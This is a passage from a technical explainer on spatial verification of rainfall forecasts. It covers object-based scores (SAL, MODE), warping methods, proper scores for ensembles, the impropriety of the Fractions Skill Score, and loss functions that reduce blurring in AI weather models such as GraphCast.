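S also runs from −2 to 2, and a positive value means that the forecast objects are too large or too flat.

The location component has two parts, each between 0 and 1:

L = |x_f − x_o|/d + 2|r_f − r_o|/d

Here x is the centre of mass of all the rain, d is the longest distance across the area, and r is the rain-weighted average distance from the objects to x.

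In this example, the observation is the 3 by 3 block at the left edge of the 10 by 10 grid, with a value of 1 in each cell. The forecast is a 5 by 5 block centred four cells further right, with a value of 0.6 in each cell.

| Quantity | Forecast | Observed | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rain | 0.15 | 0.09 | A = 0.50 |
| Total divided by peak | 25 | 9 | S = 0.94 |
| Column of the centre of mass | 6 | 2 | first part of L = 4/12.7 = 0.31 |
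| Distance of objects from the centre of mass | 0 | 0 | second part of L = 0 |

The forecast has too much rain, spread over too large an area and in the wrong place.

L has a second part because errors in opposite directions cancel in the centre of mass, as they do in the centroid distance. The next table shows this for an area 200 km across, where all storms have the same uniform intensity.

| Observed | Forecast | S | A | First part of L | Second part of L |
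|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One storm | Same storm, 40 km east | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One storm | Two storms of half the area, 40 km west and 40 km east | −0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Two equal storms, 40 km north and south of the centre | Same two storms, 40 km west and east of the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the forecast's centre of mass is correct although both storms are in the wrong place. The second part of L detects the error because the forecast storms lie 40 km from the centre of mass and the observed storm lies on it. In the third row, the storms are equally far from the centre of mass in both fields, so the forecast gets a perfect score on every component even though each forecast storm is 57 km from the nearest observed one. SAL can't detect this error because it identifies objects but doesn't pair those in the forecast with those observed.

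The object threshold can also hide the error in the second row. If the storms have 30 mm of rain, the threshold is 2 mm. A narrow band of 2.5 mm between the two forecast storms would then join them into one object centred midway between them, so the second part of L would fall to 0 and S would rise to nearly 0. The false band of rain would make the forecast look almost perfect. A single cell with 45 mm would raise the threshold to 3 mm and separate the storms again. A threshold based on a high percentile of the rainy cells depends less on one extreme value.

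In the ellipse test, Ahijevych and colleagues report an L of 0.11 for the ellipse shifted by 50 cells and 0.39 for the one shifted by 200. On the full grid the formula gives about 0.06 and 0.26, so the published calculation must have used a different area or set-up. L values can be compared only if they are calculated over the same area. The S and A components of SAL detected the ellipses that were too large, but SAL did not detect the wrong shape of geom004, which has the same total, peak and area as the observed ellipse.

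### Matching storms by their attributes

The Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation (MODE) pairs objects. *Object-based verification of precipitation forecasts. Part I* applied it to rain forecasts on a 22 km grid over the United States, and *Object-Based Verification of Precipitation Forecasts. Part II* (Davis, Brown and Bullock, 2006) applied it to storms on a 4 km grid. METplus' *MODE Tool* describes the current procedure, which has five steps.

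1. Smooth each field by averaging over a circle of radius R around every cell.
2. Keep the cells where the smoothed value reaches a threshold T. Each connected region is an object, and its cells get their original values back.
3. Calculate the attributes of each object, such as area, centroid, orientation and curvature, and of each pair, such as the distance between centroids and the area of overlap.
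4. Convert each attribute of a pair into an interest value between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (closely related), and combine these into a total interest.
5. Match forecast and observed objects whose total interest exceeds a chosen limit. Objects within one field can be merged by the same rule, or if a second, lower threshold joins them.

The total interest is a weighted average:

total interest = Σ w_i C_i I_i / Σ w_i C_i

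I_i is the interest value of attribute i, w_i is the weight the user gives it, and C_i is the confidence in it. Confidence is 1 for everything except orientation, which means little for a nearly round object. Davis and his colleagues originally gave the distance between centroids the most weight because they considered it the best sign that two storms were related.

Suppose a pair of objects has interest values of 0.6 for distance, 0.9 for area and 0.2 for orientation, with weights of 2, 1 and 1. If the objects are long and narrow, the total interest is (1.2 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.58. If they are round, MODE ignores orientation and the total is 2.1/3 = 0.70. With a threshold of 0.65, MODE would match the round objects and report their displacement, but count the long ones as a miss and a false alarm.

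As with the Precipitation Attribution Distance, the average displacement of matched pairs can fall when a storm is misplaced so far that it loses its match. A report therefore also needs the number of unmatched objects.

The median of maximum interest is a summary that includes unmatched objects. It takes each object's highest total interest with any object in the other field, then the median of these values. The result depends on which field's objects are included. Suppose there are three observed storms, each with a forecast counterpart at an interest of 0.9, and the forecast has four more storms whose interest with any observed storm is at most 0.2. The median is 0.9 over the observed storms but at most 0.2 over the seven forecast storms.

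Something similar happened with real forecasts from 32 cases in spring 2005. One model scored clearly better than another when the median covered forecast objects, but the two were almost equal when it covered observed objects. Ahijevych and colleagues attribute this to a few forecasts in which the weaker model produced many false alarms.

### How the settings change the result

The smoothing radius R and the threshold determine what counts as a storm. If a 3 by 3 block has 10 mm in each cell and R is two cells, a threshold of 3 mm gives an object of 13 cells, 4 mm gives 9 cells, 5 mm gives 5 cells, and 8 mm gives no object.

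These settings can make one kind of error look like another. Suppose the forecast has this block in the right place but with 6 mm instead of 10 mm, so the only error is in the amount. At a threshold of 5 mm, the forecast has no object, and the storm counts as missed. At 3 mm, the forecast object has 5 cells and the observed one has 13, so the forecast storm appears too small.

MODE can avoid this by choosing one field's threshold so that both fields have the same number of event cells, but this hides the error in the amount, as a percentile threshold does. It can also run every combination of several radii and thresholds, so a user can check whether a conclusion depends on them.

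Chen (2016), in *Sensitivity of model verification results to object identification parameters*, tested how the radius and threshold settings affect a version of MODE that treats time as a third dimension, so that an object is a storm's whole life. Chen compared forecasts of two storm cases from 2015 with radar-based rain estimates. Larger radii and higher thresholds gave fewer objects, and these tended to start later, probably because a storm has to grow before it passes a stricter test. If forecast storms are too weak, a fixed threshold could therefore make them appear late even when their timing is right. Chen recommends a medium radius, with a medium threshold for large storm systems and a low one for local storms. Two cases are too few to establish these as general settings.

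The size of the objects can change which of two forecasts scores better. The Procrustes method penalises a forecast for how much one must move, resize and rotate each of its objects to fit its match. The expert panel had rated the 1 June 2005 forecast much higher than the 4 June one. The method gave smaller penalties to the 1 June forecast at the scale of individual storms, but to the 4 June forecast at the scale of large clusters.

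### Bending one map into the other

Warping needs no objects. LMU Munich's *Forecast Verification*, a page from the university's meteorologists, counts this as an advantage because identifying and matching objects is often subjective. A warping method instead looks for a displacement vector u(s) at every cell s, such that the warped forecast

f′(s) = f(s + u(s))

resembles the observations. The length of the vectors measures the displacement, and the difference o − f′ is the error that moving the rain cannot remove.

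Unlike transport, warping moves values without conserving their total, so stretching a storm to twice its area doubles its rain. If a forecast storm is too large but has the right intensities, warping can shrink it to a perfect fit, and the excess rain is then reflected only in the displacement field. With enough freedom, a warp can also fit unrelated patterns, so a small remaining error is weak evidence of a good forecast unless the displacement vectors are also reasonable.

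In *FQM*, their slides on a forerunner of their later score, Keil and Craig (2008) find the vectors in stages. They first average both maps into coarse blocks, for example 16 cells wide, and shift each block by up to two block widths in any direction to minimise the squared difference. They repeat this with progressively finer blocks and add up the shifts. If the blocks halve in width down to single cells, the largest possible shift in one direction is 2 × (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 62 cells. The width of the coarsest blocks therefore largely determines how far the method can search.

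The Displacement and Amplitude Score (DAS) combines the two kinds of error:

DAS = D/D_max + E/E_0

D is the average displacement, D_max is the search radius, E is the error left after warping, and E_0 is a typical observed intensity. Keil and Craig (2009), in *A displacement and amplitude score employing an optical flow technique*, warp the forecast onto the observations and the observations onto the forecast, because false alarms can go undetected in the first warp and misses in the second. They choose the weights so that a displacement equal to the search radius is penalized as much as a pair of features too far apart to match. The enstools software package returns the two components and their sum.

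A storm missing from the forecast also has an amplitude error of 100 per cent, so leaving it out should score no better than misplacing it, but this depends on how one averages the errors in the two directions. An empty forecast has no features of its own, so if its error in that direction counts as zero and both directions have equal weight, it scores 0.5. It would then beat any forecast that displaces the storm by more than half the search radius.

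### The search radius

Suppose a storm of typical intensity is forecast perfectly except that it is 200 km out of place. Its DAS is 0.4 with a search radius of 500 km and 0.8 with a radius of 250 km, all from displacement. With a radius of 100 km, the method finds no match, so the storm counts as both a miss and a false alarm, and its DAS is 1, all from amplitude. The reach in unbalanced transport has a similar role.

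Keil and Craig's slides show this with a real rain field that the intercomparison project had shifted by known distances. The search radius was 256 km. The table converts their results to kilometres and gives the error left after warping, relative to the error in the first case.

| True shift (km) | Measured displacement (km) | Error left after warping |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 47 | 47 | 1.0 |
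| 93 | 93 | 0.9 |
| 187 | 182 | 0.9 |
| 373 | 140 | 3.1 |

The measured displacement is accurate up to 187 km. At 373 km, the measured displacement falls and the remaining error triples. Someone who looked only at the measured displacement would wrongly conclude that the 373 km forecast was better placed than the one before it.

The ellipses gave the same pattern. For the ellipse 200 km out of place, the method measured a displacement of 198 km and left almost no error. For the one 800 km out of place, it measured 147 km, over less than a tenth as many cells, and left 20 times as much error. Vectors like those for the second ellipse do not show where the rain should have been. Ahijevych and colleagues explain that they point inwards because the method reduces the squared error by shrinking a storm it cannot match.

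If the radius is very wide, the method can instead fill in a missing storm with rain from an unrelated one. The radius should therefore reflect how far out of place a forecast storm can be and still be useful to users as a forecast of the observed storm.

DAS does not use objects, but it still depends on the choice of rain threshold. With a threshold of 1 mm, it was better for 1 June (1.22) than for 4 June (1.26), in agreement with the panel. With 1.52 mm the order reversed (1.40 for 1 June and 1.37 for 4 June), and at 10 mm the score disagreed with the panel even more.

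### What a model developer learns

An average transport distance of 50 km could mean that every storm is 50 km too far east, that the storms are too wide, or that one storm is missing and the transport plan fills the gap with rain from far away. These errors call for different changes to a model. For the spring 2005 forecasts, MODE and two other object methods showed that the models produced too many storms and the matched storms were too large and too intense.

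Warping gives more detail about shape than object matching does. For geom004, the ellipse that was too wide and too flat, MODE reported a rotation. Ahijevych and colleagues found that only the field deformation methods truly captured the error, with vectors that stretched the ellipse in one direction and squeezed it in the other. *Analyzing the Image Warp Forecast Verification Method on Precipitation Fields* reports nearly exact results for all the geometric cases and for the shifted rain fields.

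The amount of warping can also reveal a weakness that an ordinary score misses. In *Spatial Forecast Verification*, a study of image warping, a model from the US weather service scored better than NCAR's models before warping, but NCAR's models needed far less deformation, and warping reduced their error much more. According to the study, the first model probably scored better at first because it spread light rain over too large an area, which would have given it more overlap with the observed rain.

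The direction of displacement errors matters as well as their length. If storms are usually forecast too far east, the model may be moving them too fast, whereas errors in all directions suggest no such common cause. Marzban and colleagues plotted the length and direction of the displacement vectors for the three models of spring 2005 and found no systematic shift.

*Pointwise is Pointless?* (2026), on AI forecasts of rain in the next few hours, uses a test that needs less computation. It shifts the whole forecast map in many directions and keeps the shift with the best score. A large shift points to errors in the motion of the rain, and a large error after the shift points to errors in its intensity or structure. The test can miss position errors when storms are displaced in different directions. If one storm is 20 km too far west and another is 20 km too far east, a shift that corrects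 the first puts the second 40 km too far east.

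## Scoring probabilistic forecasts in space

Forecasters can seldom say exactly where a storm will strike, so weather services issue probabilities or ensembles (sets of forecasts of the same situation). Most of the methods described so far compare one forecast map with one observed map. Participants in an international verification workshop in 2020 noted a lack of new spatial methods for ensembles, and Skok and Pic still call these methods underdeveloped. A score for probabilities should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. A spatial score should also tolerate small displacements. A score can do both, but several common ways of adding tolerance make it improper.

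### Transforming both fields

Pic and colleagues build spatial scores in two steps. They apply one transformation T to both the forecast and the observations, then a proper score S to the results:

S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y))

Here F is the forecast distribution, y is the observed field, and T(F) is the distribution of the transformed forecast fields. With an ensemble, one transforms each member separately. T can be the average rain in a block of cells, the total over a river basin, the highest value in a region, or the share of cells above a threshold.

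A score of this form is proper. If the outcomes follow a distribution G, the transformed outcomes follow T(G). Because S is proper, no forecast of the transformed outcome has a better expected score than T(G), and a forecast of G implies the forecast T(G). A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper if no weight is negative, so one can add scores across blocks or block sizes.

The drawback is that two forecasts with the same T(F) always get the same score. If T is the average over a block of 25 cells, the score doesn't penalise a forecast for putting a storm in the wrong corner of the block, as intended. But a forecast of 50 mm in one cell and none in the others also gets the same score as a forecast of 2 mm in every cell, although only the first could cause a flash flood. If T is reversible, as Gaussian smoothing is in principle, no information is lost, and a strictly proper score (one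 that only the true distribution optimises) remains strictly proper.

If T is the share of event cells in a window and S is squared error, the score is

(expected forecast share − observed share)²

Summed over all windows, this is the numerator of the Fractions Skill Score (FSS), which is therefore proper on its own.

Methods that do not fit this pattern need checking one by one. Pic and colleagues point out that the ensemble versions of the three SAL components (structure, amplitude and location) are not proper. These versions use the ensemble mean in formulas for which the mean is not the best choice. For amplitude, Pic and colleagues suggest instead using the squared error of the total rain, which is proper.

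### Smoothing only the forecast

Some methods, such as High-Resolution Assessment, treat the forecast values in nearby cells as extra ensemble members but compare them with the observation at a single point. This adds uncertainty about position to the forecast before scoring it. If a forecaster has already allowed for that uncertainty, the method counts it twice, and the forecaster can improve the score by leaving it out of the forecast.

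For example, suppose a storm will strike one of three neighbouring cells in a long row, with equal probability. A truthful forecast gives each of the three cells a probability of 1/3, and an overconfident one gives the middle cell a probability of 1. The table shows each forecast's expected Brier score, which is the squared difference between probability and outcome (1 or 0), summed over the row. Lower scores are better. The smoothing averages each cell with its two neighbours.

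| Forecast | No smoothing | Only the forecast smoothed | Both smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.099 |
| Overconfident | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.148 |

Smoothing turns the overconfident forecast into 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, which is exactly right. It turns the truthful one into 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9, 1/9, which is too spread out. If the observations are smoothed as well, the truthful forecast again ranks above the overconfident one.

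The score in the middle column is still proper for the smoothed forecast, so a weather service that publishes smoothed probabilities can use it to judge them. But a better score doesn't mean that the raw ensemble is better, because an ensemble with too little spread can beat a reliable one. A neighbourhood score that Stein and Stoop proposed in 2022 avoids this problem because, according to Pic and colleagues, it gathers both the forecasts and the observations from the neighbourhood.

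### Why the FSS rewards exaggerated probabilities

The numerator of the FSS is a proper score, but the FSS divides it by Σf² + Σo², the sum of the squared forecast and observed fractions. The forecaster controls Σf², so the ratio is not proper.

Suppose an event has a probability p in every case and the forecast probability is always f. With windows of one cell, each observed fraction is 0 or 1. Pooled over many cases, Σo² then averages p per case and Σfo averages fp, so

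FSS = 2fp / (f² + p)

The derivative is zero at f² = p, so the best forecast is f = √p. For an event with a 25 per cent chance, that means forecasting 50 per cent.

| Forecast probability | FSS (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 (truthful) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who always forecasts the event as certain gets the same FSS as one who forecasts its true probability, p. This holds for any p, because forecasts of f and p/f always score the same. The forecast with the highest FSS exaggerates the true probability, by a larger factor for rarer events. If the true probability is 1 per cent, a forecast of 10 per cent scores best.

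The observed fraction varies less in wider windows, which weakens the incentive to forecast above its mean. If the fraction has mean m and standard deviation s, the best-scoring forecast is √(m² + s²). With m = 0.25 and s = 0.10, this is 0.27, only slightly above the mean.

When the probability differs from place to place, the forecast with the highest FSS multiplies every probability by √(Σp / Σp²), provided that none then exceeds 1. If half of a map has a 10 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent, forecasting 15 and 76 per cent raises the FSS from 0.60 to 0.66. Percentile thresholds stop single-valued forecasts from gaining by over-forecasting, but they do not solve this problem. Although they fix the average probability, a forecaster can still exaggerate the differences between places. On the same map, forecasting 0 and 60 per cent keeps the average at 30 per cent and raises the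 FSS from 0.605 to 0.625.

In *Evaluation of probabilistic forecasts of binary events with the neighborhood Brier divergence skill score*, Stein and Stoop (2024) designed the Brier Divergence Skill Score for probability forecasts. The score removes the incentive because its reference comes from outside the forecast.

Even then, one should add up numerators and denominators over many cases before dividing. Averaging separate ratios gives most weight to cases in which the reference did well, and the outcome determines which cases those are. Suppose the event has a 25 per cent chance and the reference forecast is always 10 per cent. The reference's squared error is 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't. The average of single-cell skill scores is then highest for a forecast of 0.4 per cent, because the same squared error lowers the score 81 times as much when the event doesn't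 happen as when it does.

### Ensembles in the FSS

There are several ways to compute the FSS for an ensemble. The first is to average the members' fractions in each window and treat the result as a probability. Antonio says the FSS is usually given no probabilistic interpretation and cites 2013 work by Duc and colleagues as the exception. The second is to score each member separately and average the scores. The third is to pool the members' numerators and denominators before dividing. The fourth is to average the members' rain amounts into one map, apply the threshold and score that map.

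The next table applies these methods to the event with a 25 per cent chance, again with one-cell windows and pooled over many cases. Members that forecast the event have 20 mm of rain, the others have none, and the threshold is 8 mm. If all members forecast the event equally often, averaging their scores gives the same value as pooling them.

| Method | 25% of members have the event (truthful) | 50% | 100% |
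|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from all members | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Members scored separately | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble mean | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

No method gives the truthful ensemble the best score. Scoring members separately favours an ensemble in which every member always has the event. The ensemble mean of the truthful forecast is 5 mm, below the threshold, so the event disappears from the map.

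The methods also treat uncertainty about location differently. Suppose a 20 mm storm is certain to strike one of four cells, each equally likely. One ensemble spreads its members evenly over the four cells, and another puts them all in the same cell. Scoring the forecasts as probabilities gives the first ensemble 0.40 and the second 0.25. Scoring them member by member gives both 0.25, so the correct spread does not improve the score. Scoring the ensemble mean gives the spread-out ensemble 0 and the overconfident one 0.25, although lowering the threshold to 4 mm would raise the first score to 0.40.

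*The fractions skill score for ensemble forecast verification* (2024) compares four ensemble versions of the FSS on 1,000-member rain forecasts from a period of severe weather. Only the probabilistic FSS behaves well and depends reasonably on ensemble size. The paper derives a formula for that dependence, similar to a known result for the Brier skill score.

In the 25 per cent example, a truthful ensemble scored as probabilities gets an FSS of 0.25 with one member, 0.38 with ten and 0.40 with very many. Smaller ensembles score lower because random variation in the share of members with the event adds to the error. Scoring members separately gives 0.25 at any ensemble size. These results favour the probabilistic version over the others, but a score that improves with ensemble size is not necessarily proper, and forecasters still have an incentive to forecast √p instead of p.

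Ensemble size also affects scores that are proper for stated probabilities. If an event has a 25 per cent chance of occurring and ten members are drawn independently, the expected Brier score is best when each member has a 22 per cent chance of predicting the event. Subtracting v(1 − v)/(M − 1) from the score, where v is the share of the M members that predict the event, removes this effect.

### Amounts and spatial dependence

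The Brier score needs a threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to the whole distribution of amounts in a cell:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and y is the observation. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the observation, and the second lowers the score as the forecast's spread increases. The CRPS equals the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. If half of the members forecast 0 mm and half forecast 10 mm, and 10 mm falls, the CRPS is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 mm. A single-valued forecast of 5 mm would score 5 mm, its absolute error.

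The CRPS is strictly proper for one cell. Its sum over a map is still proper but depends only on the distribution in each cell, so it does not measure spatial dependence (which cells get rain together).

The energy score replaces the difference between two amounts by the Euclidean distance between two whole maps:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

It is strictly proper for the joint distribution of all cells. The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, compares the differences between pairs of cells:

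VS = Σ w_ij ( E|X_i − X_j|^q − |y_i − y_j|^q )²

The user chooses the power q and the weights w_ij, which often decrease with distance.

Suppose two towns each have a 50 per cent chance of rain, and it always rains in both or in neither. Three forecasts give each town the correct chance but differ in how they link rain in one town to rain in the other. The table gives their expected scores, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better.

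| Score | Both or neither (true) | Independent | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, summed over the towns | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared error of the expected share with rain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CRPS of the share with rain | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Energy score | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The difference matters if the towns lie on the same river, because the third forecast rules out rain in both towns on the same day. Neither the summed CRPS nor the squared error of the expected share, which is the numerator of the probabilistic FSS, detects this error. Scoring the full distribution of the share does detect it, so a neighbourhood score can reflect spatial dependence if it keeps the members' shares separate instead of averaging them first.

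The variogram score separates the three forecasts most clearly, but it misses some large errors. Adding 5 mm of rain to every cell of a forecast does not change its score. For a binary field, a forecast that swaps all the wet and dry cells gets a perfect score, because every pair of cells has the same absolute difference as in the observations.

A score can detect spatial dependence without tolerating displacement. For a single-valued forecast, the energy score is the Euclidean distance between the forecast and observed maps, so it has the usual double penalty. The variogram score has one too. On a grid of 100 cells, with equal weights and each pair counted once, a forecast that puts a single event cell in the wrong place scores 196, however small the displacement, while an empty map scores 99. To make either score tolerate displacement, one has to transform both fields first.

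### What propriety leaves open

Propriety guarantees that no forecast beats the truth on average, but it does not determine how two wrong forecasts rank. Pic and colleagues simulated 500 random fields on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and compared the true distribution with four flawed forecasts: one with a biased mean, one with too much spread, one with too little, and one with the wrong distribution shape. All four had about the same CRPS. The forecast with too much spread was the best of the four for the probability of exceeding 0.5, while the biased one was best for exceeding 1. A user who needs warnings at a particular level may therefore learn more from the Brier score at that level than from the CRPS.

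Pic and colleagues also tested forecasts with the right distribution in each cell but the wrong spatial structure. The energy score for the whole map did not reliably detect fields that were too rough or too smooth. The average of energy scores calculated over small blocks did detect them reliably, because distant and nearly unrelated cells no longer added noise. The variogram score was even more sensitive, especially with a low power such as q = 0.5.

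Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of weakness in time-series forecasts. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, they measured how often proper scores detect a known error in a limited sample and described the conditions under which each score is reliable. A study may have far too few cases for a strictly proper score to rank the true distribution first.

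Modellers often combine several scores. Miralles (2026), in *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling*, evaluates 20-member ensembles that add local detail to global weather fields, on a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic region. The study uses the CRPS to measure accuracy, and variograms and power spectra to assess spatial structure. Some of the spatial comparisons first average the curves over all cases, so they test whether the maps typically have a realistic amount of detail but not whether that detail is in the right places.

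### A one-dimensional test set

Until 2026, the idealised test cases for spatial scores, such as the ellipses and circles, all had single-valued forecasts. Skok and Pic then published 31 situations on a line of points, including the bell-shaped rise used earlier to show the double penalty. Twenty have a probability distribution at each point, and 11 have single values. The set also contains gradients, fronts, noise and distributions with two peaks, and users can shift the local events by up to 50 points.

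The distributions describe each point separately, but the energy score needs complete ensemble members, so Skok and Pic generated 1,000 members for each forecast, with a chosen correlation between points. The table combines results from two of their experiments, both with the bell-shaped rise as the observation. The squared error (MSE) and CRPS come from the exact distributions, and the energy score comes from ensembles with very strong correlation along the line. The last column is the FSS of the forecast mean, with a threshold of 55.

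| Forecast | MSE | CRPS | Energy score | FSS of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the right place | 0.19 | 2.34 | 25.19 | 1.00 |
| No rise, extra uncertainty in the right place | 65.07 | 4.27 | 57.81 | 0 |
| No rise | 65.07 | 4.48 | 59.78 | 0 |
| No rise, extra uncertainty 25 points off | 65.07 | 4.92 | 62.80 | 0 |
| Rise 25 points off | 109.52 | 5.96 | 82.44 | 0.27 |
| Rise 50 points off | 135.01 | 6.78 | 91.86 | 0 |
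| Dip 50 points off | 135.21 | 6.79 | 80.37 | 0 |

The three forecasts without a rise have the same mean, so they have the same squared error, but their CRPS and energy scores differ. Both scores are best for the forecast that is least certain at the location of the rise.

CRPS ranks the rise displaced by 25 points ahead of the dip, while the energy score reverses them. This happens because the ensemble is strongly correlated along the line, so each member is too high or too low almost everywhere. The forecast with the dip is too low on average, so its higher members come fairly close to the observations. The displaced rise has the right average, so moving the whole line up or down does not bring it closer. The energy score therefore favours the dip because of the assumed correlation, which the distributions at single points do not contain.

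Random variation changed some rankings even with 1,000 members. One forecast had values near 25 or 75 at every point, and its exact squared error equalled that of the other forecasts with a mean of 50. In the ensemble version it came first on squared error, with 61.74, but last on CRPS and the energy score. Again the members moved up and down together, so the random error of the mean did not cancel out along the line.

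The FSS of the ensemble mean gave the most misleading result. One of the three poor forecasts compared had a front, with high values on the left and low values on the right. It had a squared error of 362 and ranked last on MSE, CRPS and the energy score. But it ranked first on the FSS, with 0.91 against 0.00 for each of the others, because its high side covered the points where the observed rise exceeded 55. Thresholding the mean removed both the size of the errors and the forecast's uncertainty. Skok and Pic add that people might not agree on a ranking either, since all three forecasts combine several errors. The result also depends on the threshold. At 45, the correct forecast, the forecast with its rise 50 points off and the forecast with no rise all score a perfect 1.00, because they exceed 45 everywhere.

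### Is there a double penalty for ensembles?

Proper scores do not prevent the double penalty. In Skok and Pic's test, a forecast with a rise displaced by more than about 15 points scored worse than a forecast with no rise, even on the CRPS and the energy score. But the ensemble members differed only in their values and all had the rise in the same place, so the ensemble was overconfident about position.

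Suppose instead that the members place the rise at different points, with a standard deviation of 20 points around a centre that is 25 points off. If the rises are bell curves, the squared error of the ensemble mean is about 0.76 times that of a forecast with no rise, compared with about 1.6 times if all members put the rise 25 points off. An ensemble that allows for its position error can therefore beat an empty forecast even when the score has no tolerance for displacement. Under a proper score, an empty map never has a better expected score than an ensemble that matches the true distribution.

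One question in the research project Bridging The Gap, for which Skok and Pic built the test set, is whether the double penalty applies to ensemble forecasts. The project's 57 participants, from weather services and universities, include people who develop spatial methods and people who work on proper scores. According to the project, those who develop spatial methods have often given up theoretical guarantees to get methods that are easy to interpret and resist the double penalty, while those who work on proper scores have sometimes neglected interpretability.

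The project belongs to a working group of the World Meteorological Organization. Its first workshop, planned for June 2026 in Reading, was also meant to start a joint review article (Pic, 2026, *Bridging The Gap*). The test set is the first part of a larger collection. Real weather maps have at least two dimensions, and a test on a line cannot show whether a score detects a band of rain that runs in the wrong direction.

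## Ranking and training AI weather models with spatial scores

Training adjusts an AI weather model's weights to minimise a measure of error, called the loss, on past weather. A human forecaster can ignore a flaw in a score, but training pushes a model towards whatever the loss favours. Developers usually choose squared error, which favours forecasts that vary less than the observations unless the two are perfectly correlated.

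*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that training follows this rule closely. The researchers tracked temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast, a global model that Google DeepMind released in 2023. At each stage, the strength of the forecast patterns relative to the observed ones nearly equalled the correlation between the two. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and all features are harder to predict further ahead, so the blur is worst in the fine detail of long forecasts.

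Wang and colleagues' nowcasting model makes the effect visible because it has two parts. They train the first part to stay close to the observed rain, and the second adds random local detail. In a forecast of storms near Beijing in July 2025, the rain predicted by the first part had faded to a faint patch by the sixth hour. The complete forecasts still had intense cores, though their locations varied.

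Blur can also change which model ranks first. Suppose the observed field has a variance of 1. A model with realistic variability and a correlation of 0.70 has a squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.60. A model with a correlation of only 0.65, but with its variability reduced to minimise squared error, scores 1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58. The second model ranks higher although its patterns match the observations less well. To test for this, GraphCast's developers allowed for optimal blurring in their comparisons, and they concluded that smoothing alone did not explain its lead. Subich and colleagues warn that better smoothing may look like skill in simpler benchmarks, even those that compare models on a coarser grid.

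### Separating amplitude from alignment

Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that blur no longer pays. They split each global field into waves of different lengths. Let a be the amplitude of the forecast waves at one length, b the amplitude of the observed waves, and c their coherence, which is the correlation between them at that length. The squared error is then the sum over all wavelengths of

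(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first term is the error in amplitude and the second is the error in alignment. But the second term also contains a, so a model can lower it by weakening waves that it can't place. The adjusted loss replaces ab with the larger of a² and b²:

(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − c)

Weakening the forecast now increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The table shows both losses for an observed amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.5.

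| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The adjusted loss still penalises displacement, since a wave that is a quarter of a wavelength out of place has a coherence of zero. It also favours realistic patterns over smooth fields. When the position of a pattern cannot be predicted at all, a realistic pattern in a random place has an average loss of 2, while an almost flat field has a loss of 3. This bias suits a forecast meant to show one possible state of the weather, but it is wrong for a map of expected rainfall.

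To test the loss, Subich and colleagues trained the finished GraphCast model further for about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of this size from scratch. They then compared its forecasts for 2022 with those of the original model.

The main reported result is that effective resolution, the shortest wavelength that a model represents realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy at 1,250 km. The new model never smooths that much, so its figure is the wavelength below which its longer forecasts have too much energy, meaning that some of the restored fine detail is noise.

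The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts for the same time, started 12 hours apart, into an ensemble and calculated its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). They also trained two more versions for the same number of steps, one on squared error and one on absolute error. The table gives the scores for forecasts five days ahead. Lower scores are better.

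| Model | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | West–east wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More training, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| More training, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| More training, adjusted loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Part of the improvement comes from the extra training alone, and training on absolute error does about as well as the adjusted loss or better. The adjusted loss is preferable for realism, because only the model trained with it kept its fine detail. The benefit is clearest for tropical cyclones. In forecasts from the summer of 2022, the original model's storms were too weak, especially at longer lead times. The new model kept them about as strong as in the analyses it started from, with the same position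 errors.

Rain benefited least, with its CRPS improving slightly at long lead times and worsening at short ones. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is local and never negative, so splitting it into waves is less natural than for temperature or wind. *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss* (2024), a loss designed for rain, switches at random between amplitude and correlation errors. Training starts with correlation only and moves gradually to amplitude, which sharpens the forecast.

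### Making a threshold trainable

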